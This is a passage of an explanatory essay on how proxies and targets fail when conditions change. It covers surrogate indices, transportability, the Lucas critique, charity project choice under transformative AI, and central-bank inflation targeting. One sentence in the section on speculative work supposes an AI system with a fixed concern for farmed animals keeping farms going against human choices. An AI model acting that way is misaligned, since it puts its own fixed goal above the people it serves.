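Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Earlier researchers had followed the participants for nine years, so the true effect was known. In Riverside county, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the experiment and set aside its long-term outcomes. For the records, they used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme.

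Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two ways of estimating this figure early:

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Because the early gains faded, assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the programme's effect by more than 80 per cent. The surrogate index was much closer because it reflects how strongly early employment predicted later employment in the other counties. It was also close for earnings, with six quarters of data giving an estimated gain of $239 a quarter against a true gain of $249.

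This is a good result because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other counties put more emphasis on training, and its participants had different backgrounds. But all four counties were in the same state and ran the programme in the same period, so the test shows that the relation held in a different place, but not that it would hold if the economy changed.

Athey and colleagues also knew the long-term result when they judged that six quarters of data were enough. Someone using the method at the time would have seen the estimate rise from 1.1 to 6.1 without knowing where it would stop. With only three quarters of data, surrogacy clearly failed, because being in the programme still helped to predict long-term employment, but that check required the long-term outcomes. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices, recording which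 short-term measures have matched long-term results across many programmes.

The index estimate had a smaller standard error than the nine-year result, but a standard error measures only sampling noise, not the risk that an assumption is wrong. Suppose the old relation mispredicts the average outcome by at most c for any combination of short-term measures and background. In an experiment with equal groups, the estimated effect could be wrong by up to 2c if the predictions were c too high for treated people and c too low for untreated people. The possible error is smaller if the treatment barely changes the short-term measures. If c has no known limit and the outcome has no limits, the true effect could have any value.

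Surrogacy can also fail because of an unmeasured factor, even if the treatment's whole effect runs through the short-term measures, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, highly motivated people may find jobs early and also keep them. The records would then make an early job look more helpful than it is for someone who got it only because of the programme. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, found that such hidden factors biased the standard index on data from Job Corps, an American training programme. Their corrected version came close to the experimental result, but it needs other variables that can stand in for the hidden factor.

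### Adjusting a result for another population

Sometimes an experiment has measured the effect on the true outcome, but in a different population. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of "transportability" for such cases. An analyst draws a diagram of what causes what, marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations, and assumes the rest are the same. The theory then gives rules for working out whether the experiment, combined with observations from the new population, is enough to calculate the effect there.

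Suppose a trial in one town finds that an antibiotic raises the cure rate by 40 percentage points for ordinary infections and by 5 points for resistant ones. Resistant infections make up 10 per cent of cases in that town and 50 per cent in a second town. If the towns differ only in this respect, the effect in the second town is:

(40 × 0.5) + (5 × 0.5) = 22.5 percentage points

The average effect in the first town was 36.5 points, so the adjustment matters a lot. But the second town needs only a survey of which infections its patients have, not its own trial.

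Now suppose that half of the infections in the second town come from a new strain that nobody in the trial had. The analyst can find out how common the strain is, but has no data on how well the antibiotic works against it. Reweighting the trial results can't provide that information, so someone has to test the drug on the new strain or learn about its effect in some other way.

The analyst also needs to know why two populations differ. Suppose a drug works better in older people, and therefore on average in people with grey hair. A second town has fewer grey-haired people, but the analyst can't tell from their number whether the population is younger or more residents dye their hair. If the population is younger, the drug will have a smaller average effect there. If more residents dye their hair, the effect will be the same, and reweighting by hair colour would replace a correct estimate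 with a wrong one.

The same reasoning applies to one town at two times, but it is harder to use for the future because nobody can survey next year's infections.

### Allowing the relation to change

If nobody knows how the relation will change, one can ask how large a change would make the proxy misleading. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, do this for drugs that improve a surrogate but might harm patients. They start with an old study that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. Their procedure is:

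1. From the old study, estimate the average outcome at each value of the surrogate. This gives one curve for treated patients and one for untreated patients.
2. Bend both curves at random, within chosen limits, to represent ways in which the new study might differ.
3. Apply the bent curves to the surrogate values in the new study, and calculate the effect of the treatment on the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the treatment does harm.

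They call the share of harmful results the "resilience probability". The name is confusing, because a high value is bad.

Hsiao and colleagues applied the method to two HIV trials that compared taking three drugs with taking two. The surrogate was the change in patients' CD4 cell counts over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in their blood. They had both measurements for the 830 patients in the older trial, but only CD4 counts for the 352 patients in the newer one. The resilience probability was 0.014, or 7 harmful results in 500 repetitions. They conclude that the risk of harm may be low, but no one can check this against the newer trial without its data on the virus. The amount of virus is itself a surrogate for how long patients live and how well they feel.

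The result depends heavily on how much the researchers let the curves bend. In the main version of the method, the possible effects follow a normal distribution, so:

probability of harm = Φ(−D/s)

D is the effect that the old curves predict, s is the standard deviation that the bending adds, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A probability of harm of 0.014 means that D is about 2.2 times s. If the curves could bend twice as far, D would be 1.1 times s, and the probability would rise to about 0.14. One earlier study isn't enough to establish which limit is right, so Hsiao and colleagues also map which limits would keep the estimated risk low. This is probably more useful than a single probability, because a doctor can then consider whether a change outside those limits is plausible.

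In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) estimate the size of the changes from differences between several past studies. They used data on patients with schizophrenia who took either risperidone or an older drug, haloperidol. The surrogate was a score on an 18-item symptom scale, and the outcome was a score on a longer, 30-item scale. They treated each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study, held out two, and used the other 26 to assess the risk.

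The method gave a 0.15 probability of harm for one of the two, where risperidone had looked better on the short scale but worse on the long one, and 0.02 for the other, where it had looked better on both. Hsiao and Parast see this as evidence that the method can tell such cases apart. The case with apparent harm did get the higher probability, but both standard errors are above 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some psychiatrists also had as few as six patients in each group, so the apparent harm could have been due to chance too.

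The estimated probability of harm also depends on which kinds of curve the researchers allow. In one of their simulations, the true probability was 0.078. The average estimate was 0.082 when they allowed flexible curves, but 0.838 when they wrongly assumed that the average relation was a straight line.

Both versions assume that the new relation varies randomly around the old one. This is a reasonable model of differences between psychiatrists, but a poor model of a steady trend, such as growing insecticide resistance, which moves the relation in one direction.

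### Are "deep" relations more stable?

Lucas's critique suggests looking instead for relations that stay the same when policy changes. Many economists responded by building models from what they called "deep" parameters, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms. People in these models look ahead and adjust their plans when policy changes. The economists hoped that the deep parameters would stay the same even when the patterns they produced changed.

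Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested this with American data from 1966 to 1997. They compared forward-looking models, in which inflation and output depend on people's expectations, with simpler backward-looking ones, in which inflation and output depend on their own past values. The Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates in October 1979, so Estrella and Fuhrer checked whether each model's equations were the same before and after.

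The backward-looking model was more stable than the forward-looking model, the opposite of what many economists would have expected. Tests at known dates found no significant change in the backward-looking model (p-values from 0.19 to 0.66), while both versions of the forward-looking model failed every test. The simpler version failed even though it fitted the data very badly, which normally makes a change harder to detect. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, they found a significant change in the backward-looking model too (p = 0.019), though the evidence against the forward-looking models was far stronger.

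This shows that calling a parameter deep doesn't guarantee that it is stable. It doesn't show that people's preferences changed in 1979, because the forward-looking models may have described those preferences, or people's expectations, wrongly. Someone who relies on a proxy because of a convincing account of its causes should still check whether the relation held through past changes.

It was still puzzling that the backward-looking models had held up so well. To investigate, Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which the Lucas critique was true by construction. People looked ahead, and the central bank changed its policy by about as much as the Federal Reserve had. Each simulation covered the 30 years before and after the change. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested whether its equations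 had changed.

In the main simulations, the test typically detected a change about 6 per cent of the time, and at most 15.8 per cent. It would have reported a change about 5 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. When Rudebusch made the simulated economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent.

Rudebusch argues that the test rarely found a change mainly because the changes were small, and the estimated equations were similar under the old and new policies. On this view, the critique is correct but had little practical effect on these models. But the simulations left out changes in the central bank's inflation target, which would have shifted the equations more obviously. Rudebusch also reports that the economist Jesper Lindé found significant shifts in a different kind of simulated economy.

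Passing a stability test is weak evidence that policy doesn't affect a relation, since these models usually passed even though policy did affect them. It is better evidence that past changes did little damage to the relation. Rudebusch warns that the same model might not be suitable for judging a policy unlike those tried before.

### Measuring the goal in a sample

The most reliable check is to measure the goal itself, at least for a few people. Hsiao and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of direct measurements to correct predictions for a larger group. For an average, the calculation is:

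corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (true value − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a school authority uses a short online quiz to predict the reading ability of 10,000 pupils, and the average prediction is 70. Examiners then test 400 randomly chosen pupils thoroughly and find that they score 6 points below their predictions on average, so the corrected average is 64. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the corrected average is 10/√400 = 0.5 points. The quiz is still useful, even though its predictions are too high on average. If pupils' true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the authority would have to test 1,600 pupils to get the same precision without it.

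The correction needs only a random sample of the people in question, under the conditions in question, so it works even if the old relation no longer holds. It works whether the quiz became misleading because teachers drilled pupils for it or because of an outside change, as long as teachers can't give special help to the pupils in the sample.

A sample of this kind shows how well pupils read, but not whether a new teaching method helped them. To find that out, the authority would have to assign the method at random and measure reading directly in both groups. In medicine, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, by Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), encourages researchers to record the true outcome even when the main outcome is a surrogate, and to state how they plan to verify the result later.

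A long-term forecast usually implies something about the years in between, which can be checked before the final outcome is known. If the government expects a training programme to raise employment over nine years, it can also forecast employment after two and three years. A large error in those shorter-term forecasts would be an early warning that the nine-year forecast may be wrong.

### Trying the proxy in varied settings

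One can also check whether the proxy would have worked in settings that were not used to choose it. Manyara and colleagues recommend leaving out each past trial in turn, predicting its result from the others, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. Once researchers have fixed their model, they can test it further on trials that finish later.

The past settings in which a proxy was tested should differ from each other in ways that matter for the new one. A meta-analysis of 123 trials, with more than 600,000 participants, found that drugs that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more heart disease and strokes. Manyara and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the same relation holds for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disrupting nerves around the kidneys. All of the trials tested drugs, so more trials of that kind would not answer the question.

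A short record leaves a lot of doubt even if it is perfect. Suppose a proxy has worked in ten out of ten past settings, and the next setting is a random draw from the same pool. If the proxy failed in 26 per cent of all such settings, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of ten successes in a row. The next setting may also come from a different pool. Estrella and Fuhrer say of their own tests that a model that was stable through past policy changes may still fail in one that has not yet happened. Similarly, trials of pyrethroid-treated nets in a hundred districts before mosquitoes became resistant could not have shown how well the nets would work afterwards.

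### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Since no past record can cover every change, people who rely on a proxy should decide beforehand what result would make them stop trusting it. In the earlier malaria example, 80 per cent of children under nets were free of malaria. The health department could plan to test 500 randomly chosen children who sleep under nets each year, and to investigate if fewer than 75 per cent are free of malaria. If the true figure were still 80 per cent, the department would get a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time. If it had fallen to 60 per cent, the department would almost certainly notice. If the department tested only 50 children, it would get a false alarm about one year in five.

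A wet season could also bring more malaria even if the nets worked as well as before. The department can allow for this, for instance by comparing the results with those from earlier wet years. But it should choose the comparison before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to blame any bad result on the rain.

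## How should expected change alter the choice of targets and interventions?

Yearly tests, like the health department's checks on bed nets, help people notice that conditions have changed. But people have to choose between projects before that happens, and some projects need conditions to stay the same for much longer than others.

Suppose a charity can fund one of two projects. The immediate project does 100 units of good a year, starting now. The delayed project does 150 a year, but only from five years' time. Both rely on the same conditions, and neither does any good once those conditions have gone. Let h be the obsolescence rate, the yearly probability that this happens. If h is constant, the chance that the conditions still hold after t years is e^(−ht), and the expected totals are:

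- Immediate project: 100/h
- Delayed project: 150e^(−5h)/h

| Obsolescence rate (h) | Immediate project | Delayed project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5,000 | 6,790 |
| 0.081 | 1,230 | 1,230 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 910 |

(Strictly, h in these formulas is a continuous rate, so h = 0.10 means a 9.5 per cent chance of change within a year.)

The projects tie when e^(5h) = 1.5, which gives h = 0.081. More generally, waiting d years is worthwhile only if it multiplies the yearly benefit by more than e^(hd). A five-year wait has to raise the benefit by about 11 per cent at h = 0.02 and by 65 per cent at h = 0.10.

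A benefit to someone twenty years from now matters as much as the same benefit to someone today, but it is less likely to happen.

The two projects may also have different rates, so durability can matter more than an early start. If the immediate project has a rate of 0.10 and the delayed one has a rate of 0.05 because it relies on more stable conditions, the delayed project comes out ahead by about 2,340 to 1,000.

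### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10. The right method is to average each project's total over the two values, which gives 3,000 for the immediate project and about 3,850 for the delayed one, a lead of 28 per cent. Using the average h of 0.06 would put the delayed project ahead by only 11 per cent. The lead is larger when the totals are averaged because most of the expected good comes from the case in which conditions last, where the delayed project does better.

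This calculation can produce unrealistically large totals. A 1 per cent chance that h is 0.0001 would add 10,000 to the immediate project's total, but only by assuming that the project might keep doing good for thousands of years. Few real projects could, so it is sensible to limit how far ahead the calculation runs.

The choice also depends on how the chance of change is distributed over time. If conditions were certain to last exactly ten years, the immediate project would come out ahead by 1,000 to 750, and the delayed project would need more than 15 years to overtake it. But if h is constant and conditions have an even chance of lasting ten years, the delayed project comes out ahead by about 1,530 to 1,440, because conditions also have a one-in-four chance of lasting twenty. Someone who expects a sudden transformation around a particular date should therefore not use a constant rate.

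### Will cage-free pledges last?

Anima International, an animal charity, reports that its campaign against cages for hens was still its most important programme in 2025. Such campaigns persuade companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and a pledge does more good the longer it affects how hens live. Saulius modelled this in *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* by assuming that the probability of a commitment still being relevant falls each year. In the model, the median commitment stayed relevant for 37 years.

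The charity asked two advisers, who mostly work on AI, how its plans should allow for transformative AI, AI that changes almost everything about how the world works. They suggested a schedule that cut the median from 37 years to 9, though they called it oversimplified. If the rate is constant, h rises from 0.019 to 0.077. With the shorter median, a pledge that helps hens by the same amount each year would lose about three quarters of its expected value, and the delayed project's lead in the example above would shrink from 37 per cent to 2 per cent.

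The advisers doubted that a company such as McDonald's would keep its cage-free pledge through an economic transformation. The company might no longer exist, or its new managers might not feel bound by the promise. Companies have already used a rise of about 40 per cent in egg prices as a reason to drop their pledges, and they would have better excuses in a transformed economy. Caged hens might also stop being the cheapest source of eggs, in which case keeping the pledge would make no difference.

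A pledge could also become irrelevant because things went well. If AI made people much richer, they might happily pay extra for cage-free eggs, and farms would stop caging hens even without a pledge. The campaign could not take credit for that improvement.

The advisers therefore recommended counting only the good that a project does before the transformation, unless there is a specific reason to expect its effects to last. As a rough rule, they suggested that a charity might ignore benefits more than ten years away. They had spent only two or three days on the question and considered their conclusions tentative.

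Critics think zero is too low. Most people alive just after a rapid transformation would have been alive before it and would still like cheap, familiar food, so McDonald's and its policy might both survive. AI might also change the economy no more than the internet did. The advisers answered that they were only warning against assuming the pledges' value would stay constant, not predicting that the pledges would end.

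That answer supports discounting later benefits heavily, but not ignoring them. If a pledge is certain to last ten years and has a 20 per cent chance of surviving the transformation and helping hens for another 30, the later period adds six expected years to the first ten. Ignoring it would miss more than a third of the expected value.

Besides the threat from AI, production could move abroad, as it has before. Saulius expects, for example, that if Poland banned fur farming, investors would build farms in another country rather than lobby Poland to lift the ban. When independent threats can each end a project, their rates add up, so a rate of 0.06 for AI and 0.02 for relocation would give an h of 0.08.

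The advisers expected little about the world to be the same by 2035. One critic put the median date for AI to automate all remote work 20 years away and thought a yearly discount of 3 per cent was enough. At that rate (h = 0.03), the delayed project is clearly better. When forecasts differ this much, a charity can calculate the rate at which its decision would change, here 0.081, and judge whether the true rate is likely to be higher or lower. It doesn't need a precise forecast if every plausible rate is on the same side of that threshold.

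### Do high stakes justify speculative work?

A transformed world might contain far more animals than today's, for much longer. Some people therefore argue that even a tiny chance of improving it outweighs more certain work now. If a billion units of good are at stake, a project that raises the chance of getting them by 1 in 100,000 has an expected value of 10,000 units, more than anything in the table above.

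The advisers replied that a speculative project may be just as likely to do harm. Let S be the stakes, p the chance that the project brings about the good outcome and q the chance that it prevents it. The expected value is then:

(p − q) × S

If there is no reason to think that p is larger than q, the answer is zero, however large S is.

Good intentions can backfire. Suppose animal farming would otherwise die out because other foods became cheaper. An AI system with a fixed concern for the welfare of farmed animals might keep farms going so that it could improve them. Similarly, a law meant to protect animals from any genetic modification could prevent people from breeding animals that feel less pain.

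This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the size of the stakes, but it isn't decisive. If p is 1.1 in 100,000 and q is 1 in 100,000, the project is worth 1,000 units, so high stakes can still make a slight advantage valuable. The dispute is about whether anyone can detect such a slight advantage. Here it is one in a million, far smaller than the likely error in any estimate of p or q, and estimates that noisy should be shrunk heavily. Asking for a specific reason is therefore a sensible working rule, although it doesn't prove that speculative work is worthless.

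A specific reason might be a law or contract that would be hard to undo. For example, the US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, and a stronger version of that policy could keep animal farms in business even if nobody wanted the meat. The advisers thought it was worth looking for opportunities to prevent such "lock-in", but knew of no project ready for funding.

### What makes a target robust?

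A charity can't do much about how fast the world changes, but it can choose targets that depend less on current conditions. A target is more likely to last if:

- It is part of the goal, or close to it, as a shorter wait is for a hospital patient.
- Few causal steps separate it from the goal, since any of them might fail.
- Its relation to the goal has already held under varied conditions.
- People can't easily raise it without also serving the goal.

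Both the people who set a target and the people who have to meet it can weaken it. *Goodhart's law* points out that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, so they may tolerate manipulation that makes the figures look good.

A target close to the goal also lets people change their methods. Manheim gives the example of counting the hours teachers spend in the classroom. This discourages planning lessons and getting advice from colleagues, though both may make those hours more useful. Adding rules for each of these activities would only take away teachers' freedom to choose what works. If a school judged teachers by how much pupils learned, teachers could switch to a new method when an old one stopped working.

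### From money to inflation

Central banks made this kind of change when they switched from targeting the quantity of money to targeting inflation. After the breakdowns of the 1970s, Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reportedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." *Inflation Targets* (King, 2024) dates the first modern inflation targets to 1990 in New Zealand, 1991 in Canada, 1992 in Britain and 1993 in Sweden. Britain had also tried fixing its exchange rate against other European currencies. It gave this up in September 1992 because defending the pound required interest rates that were much too high for the domestic economy, and it announced an inflation target the next month.

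Inflation meets the first criterion much better than money does, because people want stable prices, not a particular quantity of bank deposits. The disadvantage is that inflation responds to central bank policy only after a long and perhaps variable delay, whereas a central bank can influence the money supply quickly (Genberg, 2002, *Inflation Targeting*).

Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018), in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, report that Goodhart himself supported the change and testified for it before New Zealand's parliament. They add that, because of the long delays, a central bank has to aim at its inflation forecast. King gives the usual horizon as 18 months to two years.

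The forecast is a new proxy, so Goodhart's law can return through it. Genberg asks whether inflation targeting will suffer the same fate as money targets, and his answer is that the objective may survive while the methods fail. A central bank usually sets a short-term interest rate. For this to affect inflation through spending, several links have to hold:

1. The short-term rate moves long-term interest rates, after allowing for expected inflation.
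2. Households and firms change how much they spend and invest.
3. Businesses change their prices in response to demand.

Financial innovation could change the first link, a new financial system the second, and foreign competition or online trade the third. Genberg therefore warns against tying inflation targeting to a fixed formula for interest rates. He prefers to define it as a statement of the goal and let the methods vary. The central banks of Germany and Switzerland worked this way even while they announced targets for money. They were aiming at low inflation, and they switched to a different measure of money when the relation between money and inflation changed.

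King's account of the financial crisis shows how a central bank can keep its target when conditions change sharply. A steep fall in the pound in 2007–09 raised import prices. The Bank of England let inflation run above target to avoid causing more unemployment, and from mid-2009 to the end of 2012 prices rose about 5.5 percentage points more than the 2 per cent target implied. By the end of 2013 inflation was back at 2.0 per cent. King counts this as a success, but he is not a neutral judge because he was the Bank's governor for most of that time.

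### A relation that only seems to disappear

A central bank can also make a relation disappear from the data even though the relation still holds. One example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when output is above its normal level. McLeay and Tenreyro (2018) explain why a successful central bank would hide it.

Suppose that:

inflation above target = 0.5 × output above normal + cost shock

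A cost shock is a change in prices not caused by domestic demand, such as a rise in the price of oil. If the bank does nothing after a shock of +3, inflation is 3 points above target. Suppose the bank wants to keep both inflation and output steady, and gives squared misses in output half the weight of squared misses in inflation. Its best response is to push output 2 points below normal, which leaves inflation 2 points above target. After a shock of −3, it does the opposite.

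In the resulting data, inflation is high when output is low. A researcher might conclude that raising output lowers inflation, although each extra point of output still adds half a point to inflation. The observed regularity has collapsed because the bank used it for control, as Goodhart's law describes. But the bank's method still works, and it would be a mistake to abandon it because the correlation has disappeared.

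Sometimes the relation really does change. Gillitzer and Simon (2015) report that the Phillips curve has become flatter since inflation targeting began, and that people's expectations of inflation have settled at the target. Businesses that expect 2 per cent inflation when they set prices may raise them less in a boom. A weak correlation could mean that the relation has changed or that it only appears to have changed, so a bank needs other evidence to tell which, such as what happens when interest rates change for reasons unrelated to the economy.

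### When the target became an assumption

By the late 2010s, central banks were worried that inflation was too low. Reinhart and Reinhart (2018) took the missed targets as confirmation of Goodhart's law, and warned that the banks were preparing for the previous problem and might not be ready for inflation that was too high. The warning was a good one, but the missed targets don't show that targeting caused the low inflation, since an outside change would have produced much the same result.

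In August 2020 the US Federal Reserve adopted "average inflation targeting", which was meant to make up for years in which inflation had been slightly too low. By the end of 2021 inflation was well above target, and King observes that the approach seems to have quietly disappeared. In 2022 inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in the United States, 10.6 per cent in the euro area and 11.1 per cent in Britain.

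King accepts that food and energy prices explain part of this, but he also blames the models that central banks used. These models assumed that people would expect inflation to return to 2 per cent because that was the target, and that this expectation would bring it back. The assumption had seemed to work for almost thirty years, but it relied on a regularity that the banks' own past policy had helped to create. People had trusted the target partly because central banks kept inflation near it, so their trust could not replace action.

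King's emphasis on money is more debatable, since he agrees that its relation to inflation has been unstable. But his criticism of the models doesn't depend on that emphasis, because a forecast that always ends at 2 per cent can't show that inflation will stay high.

Inflation may be a robust target for keeping prices stable without being enough to keep the economy stable. King notes that low and stable inflation did not prevent the banking crisis of 2007–08.

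### When a fragile proxy is the better choice

Measures close to the goal often arrive late. Manheim describes a similar problem in judging the safety of automated vehicles, where "leading" measures give early signs and "lagging" ones have a closer causal connection to safety but may come too late to be useful.

Suppose a health charity chooses one of two districts to help each year, and helping the needier one does 100 units more good than helping the other. The charity could rely on clinic reports, which identify the needier district 80 per cent of the time. On average, this would do (0.8 − 0.5) × 100 = 30 units more good a year than tossing a coin. But after each year there is a 15 per cent chance that the reports permanently become no better than a coin toss. Alternatively, the charity could build a register of deaths, which would take four years. Because deaths are rare, the register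 would be right only 70 per cent of the time, but it would stay that accurate.

The table shows the expected gain over tossing a coin, ignoring the cost of collecting the data:

| Years | Clinic reports only | Death register only | Reports for four years, then the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111 | 20 | 116 |
| 10 | 161 | 120 | 216 |
| 15 | 183 | 220 | 316 |

The fragile proxy is better than the register for the first twelve years. If the yearly chance of failure were 5 per cent, it would be better for 26 years. A charity that plans to leave in five years should not build a register for its own use, even though deaths are closer to the goal than the proxy is.

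Over longer periods, the best plan is to use the reports while building the register. This means paying for the register before the reports fail, when it is hardest to persuade anyone that the register is needed.

### Keeping options open

Another response is to build capacity that would be useful in many futures, such as savings, trained staff or good research. The two advisers recommended this to animal charities. Suppose two futures are equally likely. A specialised project does 100 units of good in the first and none in the second, while a flexible team does 70 in either. The specialised project has an expected value of 50, so the flexible team is better. Specialising would be better only if the charity were more than 70 per cent sure that the first future was coming.

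Flexible capacity is hard to evaluate, however, because nobody can observe how much good a team's skills do until the team uses them. Its managers will probably judge it by its size or budget, which are proxies many causal steps away from the goal. Someone also has to recognise when to act, and a team that always waits for more certainty does no good.

Using several proxies helps if they are likely to fail for different reasons. If two proxies each have a 20 per cent chance of failing within five years and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4 per cent. If the same event would break both, that chance is 20 per cent, so the second proxy adds no protection.

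Disagreement between proxies can also be an early warning. In the first half of 2021 the broad money supply in the United States was growing at an annual rate of more than 26 per cent, and by late that year there were more vacancies per unemployed person than at any time since the Second World War. Both were signs of high demand that a forecast tied to the 2 per cent target could miss. King doesn't want central banks to change interest rates automatically when money grows quickly, but he thinks they should have asked why it was growing so fast. A proxy that is too unreliable to be a target can still provide a useful warning, although it is easier to tell afterwards which proxy to watch, and each extra one brings false alarms and costs money to maintain.

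Manheim recommends setting dates in advance for reviewing a measure. More frequent reviews cost more but catch failures sooner. Suppose a review costs c, and a project that has stopped working wastes w a year until someone notices. With a review every R years, a failed project goes unnoticed for about R/2 years on average, so the yearly cost is roughly:

c/R + hwR/2

This is lowest when R = √(2c/(hw)). If a review costs £30,000 and a failed project wastes £40,000 a year, the charity should review about every four years when h is 0.10, and about every nine years when h is 0.02. So if conditions change five times as fast, the charity should review only a little more than twice as often.

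Some reviews should start when something happens rather than on a fixed date. Genberg describes Britain's rule that the governor of the Bank of England must write to the Chancellor if inflation is more than a percentage point from its target. The letter must explain the cause, what the Bank will do and when inflation should return to target. This prevents a large miss from going unexplained, but because inflation responds slowly to the Bank's decisions, the letter may come more than a year after the decisions that caused the miss.

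An earlier trigger would be a change in the conditions the plan relies on. A charity that campaigns for cage-free pledges could check what companies actually buy whenever egg prices jump, because that is when they are most tempted to break their pledges. It could also decide beforehand that if more than a quarter of them did break their pledges, it would stop seeking new ones and spend the money on enforcing the old ones or lobbying for a legal ban.
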